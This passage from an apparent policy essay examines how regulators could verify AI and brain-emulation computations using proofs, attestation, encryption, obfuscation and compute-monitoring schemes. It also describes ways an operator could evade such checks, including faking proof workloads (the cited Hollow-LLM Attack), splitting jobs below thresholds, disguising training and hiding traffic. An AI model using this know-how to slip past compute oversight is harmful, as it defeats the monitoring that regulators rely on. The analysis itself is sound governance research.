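Storing the values would be impractical because, at four bytes each, they would fill about 17 petabytes for every second of brain activity. Sable has a smaller version of this problem and recalculates values when it needs them. For an emulation, this would mean running the same stretch of mental life again, so proofs do not remove the moral worry about re-execution. With proofs, however, the verifier would not need thousands of accelerators, and a zero-knowledge proof would hide the person's saved state from the verifier.

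A complete chain of proofs, each starting from the final state that the previous one committed to, would also expose a secret edit to the emulation's memories. Sampling would probably miss such an edit.

The chain would produce a lot of data, but the operator could compress it with recursion, in which a new proof shows that the checking program accepted the earlier ones. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs this way but has built only the first component.

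### The label, the other programs and the chip

A valid proof establishes that the committed program gives the stated output for the stated input. As with a software hash, somebody has to connect the commitment to a description such as "the approved chatbot", and the description may be misleading even if the proof is sound. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a model can yield valid proofs while doing much less computation than its declared size implies.

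Once a regulator had inspected the program and matched it to the commitment, proofs would show whether later outputs came from that program. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment for a model with public weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Constantin reports a more specific use, in which regulators check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. A proof alone would not establish that, because it only shows that an approved model produced particular answers.

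As with re-execution, the operator could also run undeclared work and not produce proofs for it. Proofs could make such work harder to detect. At a 70-fold slowdown, an operator that proved every answer would spend nearly 99% of its GPU time on proving. If it secretly found a way to prove twice as fast, it could free almost half its chips without changing the proofs it delivered. Given how quickly these systems have improved, a verifier could not safely assume that the operator had no method faster than the best published one.

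A proof also does not show which chip did the work or when. An operator could produce the proof on chips in another country, or a week after the original calculation. The verifier would need something like attestation to learn these facts.

| | Attestation | Re-execution | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what must the verifier trust? | The chip's maker, and the physical protection of its keys | The machine that repeats the work, and whoever controls it | The cryptography, and the program that checks the proof |
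| How much does it cost? | Little extra computing, but it needs suitable hardware | About as much computing as the original work, for each sample | About 40 to 95 times the original GPU time in recent tests on AI inference |
| What does it reveal? | The chip's identity and hashes of its software | The data, and the weights or saved state, to the machine repeating the work | The statement and the commitment, and nothing more if the proof is zero-knowledge |

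Proving only a random sample of the records would reduce the cost. Proving the 3,200 exchanges in Cankaya's example of a chatbot audit would take about 125 GPU-hours at Sable's speed on the 32-billion-weight model and cost a little over $300. Re-execution would take far less computation, roughly one GPU-hour for a larger model. The extra cost of proofs is justified mainly when the operator and the verifier cannot agree on a machine they both trust with the weights. They would then need a zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve, which has so far handled only 1,024 tokens at a time.

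## Encrypted and obfuscated programs

A cryptographic proof can tie an answer to a particular program, but someone still has to decide whether that program is an emulation. This can be difficult even for a regulator who has the complete source code. If the operator encrypts or scrambles the program, the regulator may have no readable code.

### No test can recognise every emulation

Whether a program is an emulation depends on what it does, regardless of how it is written. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly answer such a question for every program, unless the property is trivial, meaning that either every program has it or none does.

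The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H's output is that D will stop, and stops otherwise. H is wrong about D, so no perfect checker exists.

Suppose a detector E could recognise every emulation. A known brain emulation M and any other program Q can be combined into one program that first runs Q, ignoring its output, and then runs M. The combined program emulates a brain if Q stops, but if Q runs forever it never reaches M and emulates nothing. E's output for the combined program would therefore show whether Q stops. That would solve the halting problem for every Q, so E cannot exist either.

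Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem covers only the outputs that programs give for their inputs, while an emulation must also reproduce what happens inside the brain. The argument with Q and M works for both outputs and internal processes.

Real computers have finite memory, so one running without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An observer could in principle settle the question by waiting for this to happen, but the wait could be impossibly long, because a machine with one petabyte of memory has about 2^(8 × 10^15) possible states.

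A regulator doesn't need to judge every possible program. Rice's theorem allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". The regulator could refuse to approve any program the checker cannot clear, giving operators a reason to write programs that are easy to check. Some harmless research code would be rejected too. The regulator can also ask a narrower question, such as what a program did in the past hour, and answer it by rerunning that hour's computation. So Rice's theorem is a minor obstacle when the code is readable and the operator cooperates.

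### Four ways to hide a program

Companies and cryptographers have developed four main ways to run a program on a machine without letting the machine's owner read it. They differ in what the owner and an outside verifier can still find out.

| Method | What the chip's owner can see | What a verifier can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Hours of use, power draw and network traffic | Hashes of the software, if it attests to the verifier |
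| Homomorphic encryption | The steps of the calculation and the amount of data, but none of the values | The same as the owner, unless the key holder cooperates |
| Secret sharing | The same, for each owner of a machine holding one share | Everything, if the verifier obtains all the shares |
| Obfuscation | The scrambled program, its size, and its answers to any input | The same as the owner |

### Trusted execution environments and the cloud provider

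Cloud providers are well placed to classify workloads for a regulator, because they often collect readings from their chips already. Providers lose much of this information under confidential computing, in which customers run their programs inside trusted execution environments. The driver that supplies NVML readings runs inside the customer's encrypted virtual machine, where the provider cannot access it. On the H100, Nvidia also disables the detailed performance counters in this mode, because an attacker could use them as a side channel.

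The provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and it can meter their power from outside. A classifier that uses the chip's own counters, such as Rahman and Tajdari's, would need software inside the virtual machine to report them. The customer would have to agree to run this software, or a rule would have to require it.

Unlike the other three methods, a trusted execution environment can attest to the software it has loaded, so a customer can hide a program from the provider and still identify it to a regulator. The regulator could require this attestation from anyone who rents thousands of chips in confidential mode. Trusted execution environments are also much faster than the other methods and already on sale, so a regulator is likely to encounter them first.

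### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with data it cannot read. The customer encrypts the data and sends it to the machine, which returns an encrypted result that only the customer's key can decrypt. An inspector who seized the machine would find only encrypted numbers.

A toy version shows how this is possible. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count, and the secret key is 37. To encrypt a bit, the customer picks a random number a and a small error e, and calculates

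b = 37a + e + 50 × bit

The encrypted bit is the pair (a, b). For a bit of 1, with a = 12 and e = 2, the pair is (12, 96). For a bit of 0, with a = 81 and e = −3, it is (81, 94).

The machine can add the two pairs without knowing the key, which gives (93, 90). The customer then subtracts 37 × 93 from 90 and gets 49. That is much closer to 50 than to 0, so the sum of the two bits is 1.

In practice, the key contains hundreds of numbers or more. Without the errors, anyone with enough pairs could find the key by ordinary algebra. Finding it despite the errors is called the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. LWE is part of lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions.

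The errors also make homomorphic encryption slow. They grow with every operation, and in the toy version an error above 25 would give the wrong answer. The machine has to refresh the encrypted values before the errors get too large, which takes a lot of computing. Encrypting each bit separately also takes thousands of times as much memory as storing the bits unencrypted. Faster schemes use structured lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern lets one encrypted object hold thousands of values.

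### Could a brain run under homomorphic encryption?

On ordinary processors, homomorphic encryption typically makes a calculation thousands of times slower, and often much more. Intel and several start-ups have been developing special chips for it. AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021) that the slowdown would eventually settle at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

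Even that would be too slow for a human emulation on current estimates. If the emulation needs ten thousand accelerators without encryption, it would need one million to ten million with encryption. On the original ten thousand, one day of emulated life would take between 100 days and nearly three years.

Those figures omit extra computation specific to brain simulations. Event-driven simulators skip the synapses that no spike has reached, which can be 9,999 of every 10,000 at each step. But a machine that cannot read the data cannot determine which neurons fired, so it must process every synapse.

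Hiding the wiring would be harder still, because the machine could not look up where to send a spike. A complete table of possible connections is far too large to store for a whole brain. The program could instead shuffle the encrypted spikes in a fixed pattern that never reveals their destinations, but this would take far more computation than an ordinary look-up. An operator could leave the pattern of connections readable and encrypt only the connection strengths and the brain's activity. That would take less computation but expose part of what makes the emulation a particular person.

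Running a human emulation under homomorphic encryption is therefore infeasible for now. It would become more realistic if a much coarser model of the brain were good enough. If an emulation needed only 100 accelerators, offsetting a thousandfold slowdown would take 100,000, which is within the range of a very large AI data centre.

Homomorphic encryption also normally hides only the data. The machine's owner can still read the program's steps, and could recognise a program for simulating neurons. A customer can hide the program as well by encrypting it as data for a general interpreter to run, though this makes it run even slower.

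### Secret sharing

In secret sharing, several machines each hold a piece of every number, and no piece means anything on its own. Suppose a simulated neuron has a stored value of 42 and receives an input of 17, again modulo 100. To share 42 among three machines, the customer picks two random numbers, 61 and 93, and chooses the third so that the total ends in 42. It shares 17 in the same way. Each machine then adds its own two numbers:

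| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C | Last two digits of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 61 | 93 | 88 | 42 |
| New input | 25 | 70 | 22 | 17 |
| Sum | 86 | 63 | 10 | 59 |

The sums total 159, and the last two digits, 59, are the correct answer to 42 + 17. The machines exchanged no messages, and no single machine's data revealed 42, 17 or 59. Even if A and B pooled their shares, the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99, so every value of the secret would remain equally likely.

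Multiplying two secret numbers x and y takes more work, because the machines have to communicate. One method starts with random numbers a and b and their product c, which the machines also hold only as shares. The machines reveal x − a and y − b, which look random to anyone who doesn't know a and b. They then use the formula

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

For example, let x = 6, y = 7, a = 31 and b = 58. Modulo 100, c is 98, and the machines reveal x − a, which is 75, and y − b, which is 49. The formula gives 98 + 4,350 + 1,519 + 3,675 = 9,642, and the last two digits are 42, or 6 × 7. Each machine can calculate its share of the answer from the two revealed numbers and its shares of a, b and c.

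These exchanges would slow an emulation badly if the machines were far apart. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. An emulation that takes 10,000 steps per second of brain activity must test at each step whether any neuron has crossed its threshold. Even if each test needed only one exchange between machines that far apart, the delays would total 50 seconds for each second of brain activity. Putting the machines in one building would almost eliminate the delays but make it easier for one party to gather all the shares.

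A regulator with legal power over all three owners could reconstruct everything by ordering them to hand over their shares. If one owner were in a country that refused to help, the other two shares would be useless. In other versions, any two of the three shares are enough, which protects the customer against losing a machine but also makes the regulator's task easier.

The same mathematics could help a regulator. In multi-party computation, several parties calculate something from their private inputs and learn only the result. The operator could contribute its code and the regulator a secret classifier, and both would learn only whether the classifier had flagged the code. The operator would then have no copy of the classifier to practise evading. But it could submit a harmless program instead of the one on its chips, so the regulator would still need something like an attested hash to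 check that the two programs match.

### What obfuscation hides

An obfuscated program runs on ordinary inputs and gives ordinary answers, but its code is unreadable. Software companies have long shuffled the code of games and other products to hinder copying or tampering. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares these methods to the Caesar cipher and notes that people regularly break them. Cryptographers want obfuscation whose security they can prove.

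Ideally, someone with the obfuscated program would learn nothing beyond what they could discover by sending it inputs and reading the answers. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs that reveal a secret when given their own code as input, even if that code is obfuscated. For example, a program could contain two long random numbers, α and β, and a secret message. If it receives α, it returns β. If it receives a program, it tests whether that program turns α into β, and returns the message if it does.

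Someone who can only send inputs has almost no chance of guessing α or writing a program that passes the test. But someone with the obfuscated code already has a program that passes, and can run it on its own code. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated program must still turn α into β. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that obfuscation works for every program, but because such programs are contrived, it does not show that an obfuscator would fail on an emulation.

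Researchers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, such as one that calculates (x + 1)² and one that calculates x² + 2x + 1. After obfuscation, no feasible test can tell which of the two someone started with. Early constructions relied on mathematical assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction based on four assumptions with longer histories:

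- LWE is hard.
- A related problem is hard, in which most of the errors are zero but the rest can be large.
- A standard problem in certain mathematical groups used in cryptography is hard.
- A very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, can produce numbers that look random.

This form of obfuscation leaves a program's outputs visible. Anyone with an obfuscated chatbot can chat with it, and a regulator who obtained an obfuscated emulation could run it and ask it questions. The program's size remains visible too. A petabyte-sized weather forecasting program would attract attention if others fit on a laptop.

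But obfuscation could defeat a rule that treats emulations differently from simulations. If two programs of equal size gave identical outputs and only one reproduced the brain's inner workings, nobody could tell from the obfuscated code which one they had. Power readings would not help, because the guarantee holds even against someone who has the whole obfuscated program and can watch every step. The guarantee applies only when the two programs match on every input, though, and in practice a learned model would rarely match an emulation that exactly.

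All this is theoretical for now because it takes too much computing time and storage. *Bad directions in cryptographic hash functions* (Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues, 2015) quotes researchers who had obfuscated a program of just 16 logic gates the year before. This took about seven hours on a 32-core machine. The result filled 31 gigabytes and needed about three hours to process one input, even though the researchers had chosen an unusually low level of security.

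The newer constructions have better foundations but are also impractical. Buterin puts their running time at more than λ^10, where λ is a measure of security that cryptographers usually set at 100 or 120. For λ = 100, that is 10^20 steps, or more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Buterin is hopeful that new ideas will reduce this to about a day on a powerful GPU, as happened with some earlier kinds of cryptography. He thinks that would be fast enough for many uses, but it is unlikely to be fast enough for running a brain.

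### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Homomorphic encryption and obfuscation are secure only if certain problems are hard, and in October 2026 an AI model overturned a well-known belief about hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

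OpenAI's algorithm refutes this. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives its running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), leaving out smaller factors. This eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c but still grows very quickly. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

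The Cryptography Incident Review Group reviews newly discovered attacks, and its members include Jain and Lin. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions, in a footnote, recent attacks that use the refutation against structured lattices, the kind that make homomorphic encryption faster. These attacks run on ordinary computers and take "slightly subexponential" time. The statement does not mention homomorphic encryption or obfuscation.

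The cryptographer Nigel Smart had ChatGPT derive one attack of this type. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents the attack for mathematicians to review and does not claim that it is practical. It would outperform existing attacks only on problems of astronomical size.

CIRG mainly discusses a separate discovery by Anthropic, a quantum algorithm for attacking some structured lattices. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind in Jain and colleagues' LWE assumption. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that systems based on unstructured lattices are secure against quantum computers.

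### Hiding a program is not hiding a data centre

None of the four methods hides that a large computation is running, and all except the trusted execution environment make it much larger. Ten thousand accelerators drawing 700 watts each use 7 megawatts. If homomorphic encryption slowed the same emulation by Christiano's lower guess, running it at the same speed would take a million accelerators and 700 megawatts, not counting cooling. An operator could not easily hide the building that housed them or its connection to the grid.

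Encryption removes finer evidence. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy used by a multiplication depends on the numbers being multiplied, but encrypted numbers look random whatever they represent. A program under homomorphic encryption has to follow the same steps for every input, so its timing and memory accesses would not reveal bursts of spikes. A current probe could probably recognise the encryption itself, which involves long stretches of integer arithmetic on very large objects, but it could not distinguish an encrypted brain simulation from an encrypted set of bank records.

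The regulator could then ask the operator to identify the program and treat a refusal as grounds for investigation. This would be manageable if only a few sites ran encrypted computations at that scale, but harder if confidential computing became the default in every data centre, because refusing to reveal a program would no longer be unusual.

### A sealed home for an emulated person

Christiano wants to use the same techniques to protect emulated people. Whoever owns the hardware could copy an emulated person and run the copies in terrible conditions. He imagines giving each person a virtual home, a program that controls what they see and hear and lets them refuse messages or pause themselves. Each person would obfuscate themselves and their home together as one program, distribute the result, and try to destroy every unprotected copy.

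Obfuscation normally applies to a single calculation, while a person has to keep running. So Christiano obfuscates a controller that advances the person by one step and contains a secret key. At each step the controller does the following:

1. It checks its own signature on the person's saved state.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It calculates the next state from the current one and the new input.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state and releases it with any output.

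The hardware's owner can store the encrypted state but cannot read it or edit the person's memories.

Christiano estimates that obfuscation would slow the program by a factor of around 10^10. On hardware that could otherwise run the person at natural speed, one second of life would take more than 300 years. He suggests obfuscating only a small controller and leaving most of the computation to homomorphic encryption, or to ordinary hardware whose results the controller could check. He adds that the design can require less computation because it only has to hide the state of the brain, not the fact that a brain simulation is running. With these improvements, he would not be surprised by a final slowdown of only a factor of two, but he also considers factors of 10 or 10,000 plausible.

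The home would not stop the owner from copying the whole sealed program. An attacker could save a snapshot and try a billion messages on it until one persuaded the person to do something harmful, such as reveal their own code. Buterin likewise notes that obfuscating a program does not stop anyone from copying it.

Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant device with its own signing key and a counter. The device signs each new input together with the current count and then advances the counter. The controller accepts an input only if the signature is valid and the count matches the person's current step. An attacker who restored an old snapshot could not give it a new input, because the device's count would already be past the snapshot's step. To create an authorised copy, the person would need a second device.

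He also describes a version for simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and can reveal only one. The controller hashes the proposed input to get 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret one of 100 devices reveals. A different input would give different bits, so at least one device would have to reveal both its secrets.

With either version, an attacker could still replay an old snapshot with exactly the inputs it had already received. The attacker would gain little, because the replayed person would do nothing new, but the replay raises the same moral worry as re-execution.

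### What the regulator would want to see

This design might suit a regulator who only wants to limit the number of copies. Every authorised copy would need its own certified device, so the regulator could count devices without inspecting anyone's mind. But the count would cover only people who had sealed themselves, because an unprotected copy could run on any suitable hardware. An operator who extracted a device's signing key could also run any number of timelines.

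The conflict is sharper when the regulator wants to know how an emulated person is being treated. An abuser with an unprotected copy could write a cruel simulated home and seal the person inside it. The regulator could run the sealed program and ask the person about their life, but the home would control which messages reached the person and which replies got out. Bostrom and Shulman propose that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of housing digital minds, which would require some way past the seal. But anyone who corrupted an inspector or stole the keys could get past it the same way.

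As a compromise, the regulator could inspect the home and leave the person's memories private. A home could be a standard program, published and small enough to audit. Before the combined program was sealed, the regulator would need evidence that it contained an approved home and someone who had consented. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the home was the approved one without exposing the person. Consent would be much harder to establish, since anyone with an unprotected copy of the person could run it repeatedly until it agreed.

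## Splitting one computation across many chips

Encryption hides what a program does but not its size. An operator can hide that too by dividing the program into pieces and running them on different chips. A human emulation spread over 12,500 accelerators would put about 7 million neurons on each. That is fewer than in the Allen Institute's mouse cortex simulation, so even an excellent classifier applied to one chip could label its work as ordinary neuroscience. A piece may also be too small for the provider to report, or it may run in another provider's building, where the first provider has no readings.

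### Compute structuring

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the term compute structuring for splitting or modifying a workload to avoid regulation. The name comes from finance, where people break up large payments to stay below the amount a bank must report. They consider three kinds:

- A customer trains a model in a series of jobs, each starting from the partly trained weights of the last.
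- Several accounts train copies of the same model at the same time and periodically exchange updates.
- A customer disguises training as inference or as something unrelated to AI, such as weather forecasting.

The proposed defence assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest training runs. For each job, a provider records the total number of operations, the operations per second, the bandwidth between servers and the data exchanged with other jobs. It also verifies the customer's identity. Providers then share the records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names.

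The provider screens jobs in two steps. It first compares each job's total operations, speed and internal bandwidth with three thresholds. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. Seferis and Fist suggest deliberately setting the threshold for total operations low, at 10^24 if the law applies at 10^26. The provider then adds up the operations of each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran together and exchanged a lot of data. Forty jobs of 3 × 10^24 operations each would add up to 1.2 × 10^26, which is enough to trigger an inspection.

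Seferis and Fist argue that customers cannot defeat the first step by disguising a job, because they can add fake activity but cannot reduce the computing the job needs. Heim and colleagues also consider it very difficult for customers to falsify billing records such as hours of hardware use. Seferis and Fist's argument is convincing for large pieces, but a piece below all three thresholds is never added to the sum. Many large chatbot services and climate models would exceed at least one threshold, so without a good classifier the providers would flag far too many innocent customers. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defence fails if customers can disguise training from the provider that hosts it. Nobody has tested the scheme on real jobs.

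The scheme also depends on developers being impatient. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody will spend more than about 18 months training a model, and they count a delay of three years or more as success because the field will have moved on. A strict treaty would weaken this assumption by slowing the whole field. And someone who wants to run an emulation of a particular person may not be competing with anyone.

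### When communication gives the work away

Splitting a job can make it easier to detect, because the pieces have to communicate. This communication helped Rahman and Tajdari's classifier when all the GPUs were in one machine. But training across distant sites can use much less communication if each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often reduce the exchanges by as much as a factor of 500.

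Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large, regular flow of data. Rahman is less optimistic in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which simulates a developer who uses only sites with the computing power of 16 H100s or less, the registration threshold in the strictest proposal. Ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second join the sites. The hardware for a run of 10^25 operations, a threshold in the EU AI Act, would cost about $31 million, roughly three times the cost of training in one place. Each site would need less than 40 megabits a second, and the developer could hide this data flow in irregular, encrypted traffic.

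Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would cost $3.8 billion. Much of that computing would be wasted, and the model would only match one trained efficiently with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23, so the higher estimates are extrapolations. Connection delays made no significant difference in the simulation, because sending each update took far longer than the delay.

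### How much data would a split emulation send?

Two sites could not each run half of a brain emulation for an hour and then combine the results, because each neuron's next state depends on spikes from the other half. Sites training a model can work separately because each trains its own copy, and the copies can be averaged later.

The traffic is easy to estimate:

neurons × spikes per second × bytes per spike = 86 × 10^9 × 1 × 5 = 430 GB a second

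Five bytes are enough to give each of 86 billion neurons its own number, and the time of the spike can come from the message that carries it. The estimate counts each spike once, before the network copies it to its destinations. Du, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations*, put the total at over one terabit (125 GB) a second, reasonably close to this estimate. Elsewhere they mention petabytes a second, perhaps because they count a separate copy for every synapse.

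The firing rate is the least certain number; one spike a second is a round figure chosen for convenience. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) ran a network of 86 billion simple neurons at average rates of about 7, 15 and 30 spikes a second.

| Assumptions | Traffic at natural speed | Traffic at one hundredth of natural speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 spike a second, 5 bytes each | 430 GB/s | 4.3 GB/s |
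| 0.1 spikes a second | 43 GB/s | 0.43 GB/s |
| 7 spikes a second | 3,010 GB/s | 30 GB/s |
| 30 spikes a second | 12,900 GB/s | 129 GB/s |
| 1 spike a second, compressed to about 1.4 bytes | 120 GB/s | 1.2 GB/s |
| 1 spike a second, with every spike copied to nine other sites | 3,870 GB/s | 39 GB/s |

The compressed figure is the theoretical minimum if neurons fire independently and the program sends spikes every millisecond. Putting neurons that communicate heavily on the same GPU, as Du and colleagues did, could also reduce the traffic. Lu and colleagues found that this kind of placement cut traffic on the busiest connections by up to about half.

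A company that owns several data centres could handle any of these data rates. Servers in a modern data centre commonly have links of 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, and nine of those would carry 430 GB a second. Someone using household connections would need the average upload capacity of about 600 American homes to send even 4.3 GB a second.

### How delay limits speed

Distance is harder to overcome, because no signal travels faster than light. If the sites must exchange spikes at fixed intervals of simulated time, and each exchange has to arrive before the next interval can start, then

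speed relative to life ≤ simulated time between exchanges ÷ delay on the link

If the sites exchange data every simulated millisecond and each exchange is delayed by 10 milliseconds, the emulation can run at no more than a tenth of natural speed. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Sites 100 kilometres apart would have a delay of about half a millisecond, which need not slow the emulation at all. Over the 100-millisecond connections in Rahman's simulation, the emulation could run at no more than a hundredth of natural speed.

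One millisecond is a reasonable starting point, since Lu and colleagues' program advanced in steps of that length and left out the time spikes take to travel along nerve fibres. Including those delays would help the operator, because a spike that takes five milliseconds to arrive in the brain can spend five milliseconds of simulated time on the network. In Feng and colleagues' human-sized network, delays ranged from 1 to 354 steps and averaged 76, which would be 7.6 milliseconds at a typical step of 0.1 milliseconds. If an operator could divide a brain so that every connection between sites took at least five milliseconds, a 10-millisecond link would let the simulation run at up to half of natural speed. A single group of faster connections between sites would lower that maximum.

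An emulation that is already slow would slow down much less. Lu and colleagues' simulation took 65 to 119 milliseconds to compute each one-millisecond step. Waiting another 10 milliseconds at each step would have increased its running time by at most about 15%.

### Who would accept a slow emulation?

An employer competing in Hanson's labour market probably would not accept a slow emulation. At a tenth of natural speed, an eight-hour task takes 80 hours, and the emulation occupies its petabyte of memory the whole time. At a hundredth of natural speed, a reply that takes a person ten seconds takes about 17 minutes.

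Neuroscientists already accept simulations this slow. A family might also accept them to keep a relative running until hardware improved, or a government might to question a stolen copy in secret. Someone who wanted to mistreat an emulated person might not care about speed either, although a year at a hundredth of natural speed contains less than four days of experience. A regulator could therefore give slow emulations low priority if it was worried mainly about wages, but not if it was worried about abuse.

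Making more copies avoids the speed problem, because ten complete copies at ten providers don't need to exchange data and can each run at full speed. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the parts of a job need almost no communication. They regard this as a possible future problem for training, but it would be normal for copied emulations.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

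A regulator could restrict communication between chips directly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which approved groups of chips communicate at full speed but have only slow links to everything else. Scher and Thiergart work out an example with groups of 128 H100s.

Scher and Thiergart start from Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one full set of gradients is about 812 GB. Exchanging it once per training step, every 6.2 seconds, requires 131 GB a second in each direction. For inference, the same group of chips needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text a second. They then assume that better methods make the exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer, which reduces training traffic to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second,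 or one megabit. That is enough for the text but would slow training across groups about a hundredfold.

The same limit would slow a human emulation much more. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, so a one-petabyte emulation would fill 98 groups. At one spike a second per neuron, each group would have to send about 4.4 GB a second, even if it sent each spike only once. At 125 kilobytes a second, the emulation would run about 35,000 times slower than real time, taking almost ten hours for one second of experience.

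That protection disappears if the emulation fits inside one group. A mouse emulation of one to two terabytes would already fit. A human emulation would fit if chips had about 100 times as much memory, or if a much coarser model were good enough. It could then exchange text with the outside world as easily as a chatbot does.

The limit would also inconvenience legitimate users. Loading Llama 3.1 through a one-megabit link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, such as once every 48 hours. Images and video might need exceptions to the limit. The verifier would need cameras and inspections to make sure nobody added a cable, and perhaps metal enclosures to block hidden radios. Scher and Thiergart still think the scheme could be ready in less than two years.

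O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list several unsolved problems, including how to replace a broken chip without creating a way around the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that such limits will lose much of their value as distributed training improves. This matters less for emulations, because better training methods would not reduce the number of spikes a brain has to exchange.

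### Pooled records and identity checks

Pooled records could help detect copies that never communicate. Suppose a customer has permission to run one copy of an emulation and starts it at three providers. Each provider finds a valid permit, and only a shared register would show that the customer has used it three times. Besides the computing figures that Seferis and Fist propose, the providers would have to record something that identifies the emulation, such as an attested hash of its starting file.

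A shared register depends on accurate customer identities. Seferis and Fist's method adds up jobs by customer, so it would count three shell companies with the same owner as three customers. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the information they give, such as names, addresses and device details. They suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks use for risky clients, in which investigators look for the person or company that ultimately controls an account. Such checks would be affordable because few customers rent computing on this scale.

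Providers may also be unable to tell which jobs are exchanging data. The method for finding parallel training requires this information, but Rahman points out that developers can hide it by sending encrypted updates through intermediate servers. A split emulation's traffic would be harder to hide because it is much larger and nearly continuous. It could still go unnoticed between two data centres that normally exchange terabits a second.

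### Borders and unregistered chips

A national regulator can order providers in its own country to share records, but not those abroad. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could move to countries with less oversight. Splitting one emulation between distant countries would slow it down, but moving a complete copy abroad would not.

Pooled records also say nothing about chips that an operator owns and has not registered. Rahman rates several ways to find such chips, or to make them less useful for secret training:

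| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Registration of clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

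Location checks would not cover many chips already in use, which lack the necessary firmware. Operators can also combine old and new chips in one training run. Mueller, whose view is the most sceptical that Ansari discusses, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers everywhere. Folding@Home, a science project that ran on volunteers' computers, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Those computers could work on separate tasks, though, which the parts of a single brain cannot.

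The memory threshold might work better against emulations than against training. A developer can train a smaller model to fit the available memory, but an emulation has to keep every synapse. Existing and proposed registration rules count only computing power, and under the strictest of them an unregistered cluster of older chips could have 4,000 GB of memory. A one-petabyte emulation would need 250 such clusters. A memory limit of 1,280 GB would raise that to about 780. Workers would have to install and maintain the hardware at every site, and Rahman notes that each of them could report the operation.

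## What these methods can support in rules on AI inference

Most proposals to limit AI through computing power concern training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a single model, so a regulator has time to notice the run and can examine the model. Inference consists of small, separate requests. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, an exchange of 6,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^15 operations, or roughly a second on one H100 at full speed. A training run of 10^26 operations takes as much computing as about 80 billion of these exchanges.

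Inference doesn't need a large site either. At one byte per weight, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 fit on six H100s, so a single eight-chip server could answer prohibited queries continuously. Eight chips is far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect.

Permitted and forbidden requests also use the same model. A chatbot might explain a piece of malware to a hospital's security team and then help an attacker improve it. Both times, the chip uses the same weights and does the same kind of multiplications, so the attested hash is identical and the power draw is nearly identical. Only the text differs, and even the text may not be enough to tell the two requests apart, because the attacker can claim to work for a hospital.

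### Six things a rule might depend on

A verifier would need to know different things to enforce different rules on inference. The table gives a rough judgement of whether the evidence could support enforcing each kind of rule against a cloud tenant, a company that owns its chips, and a state.

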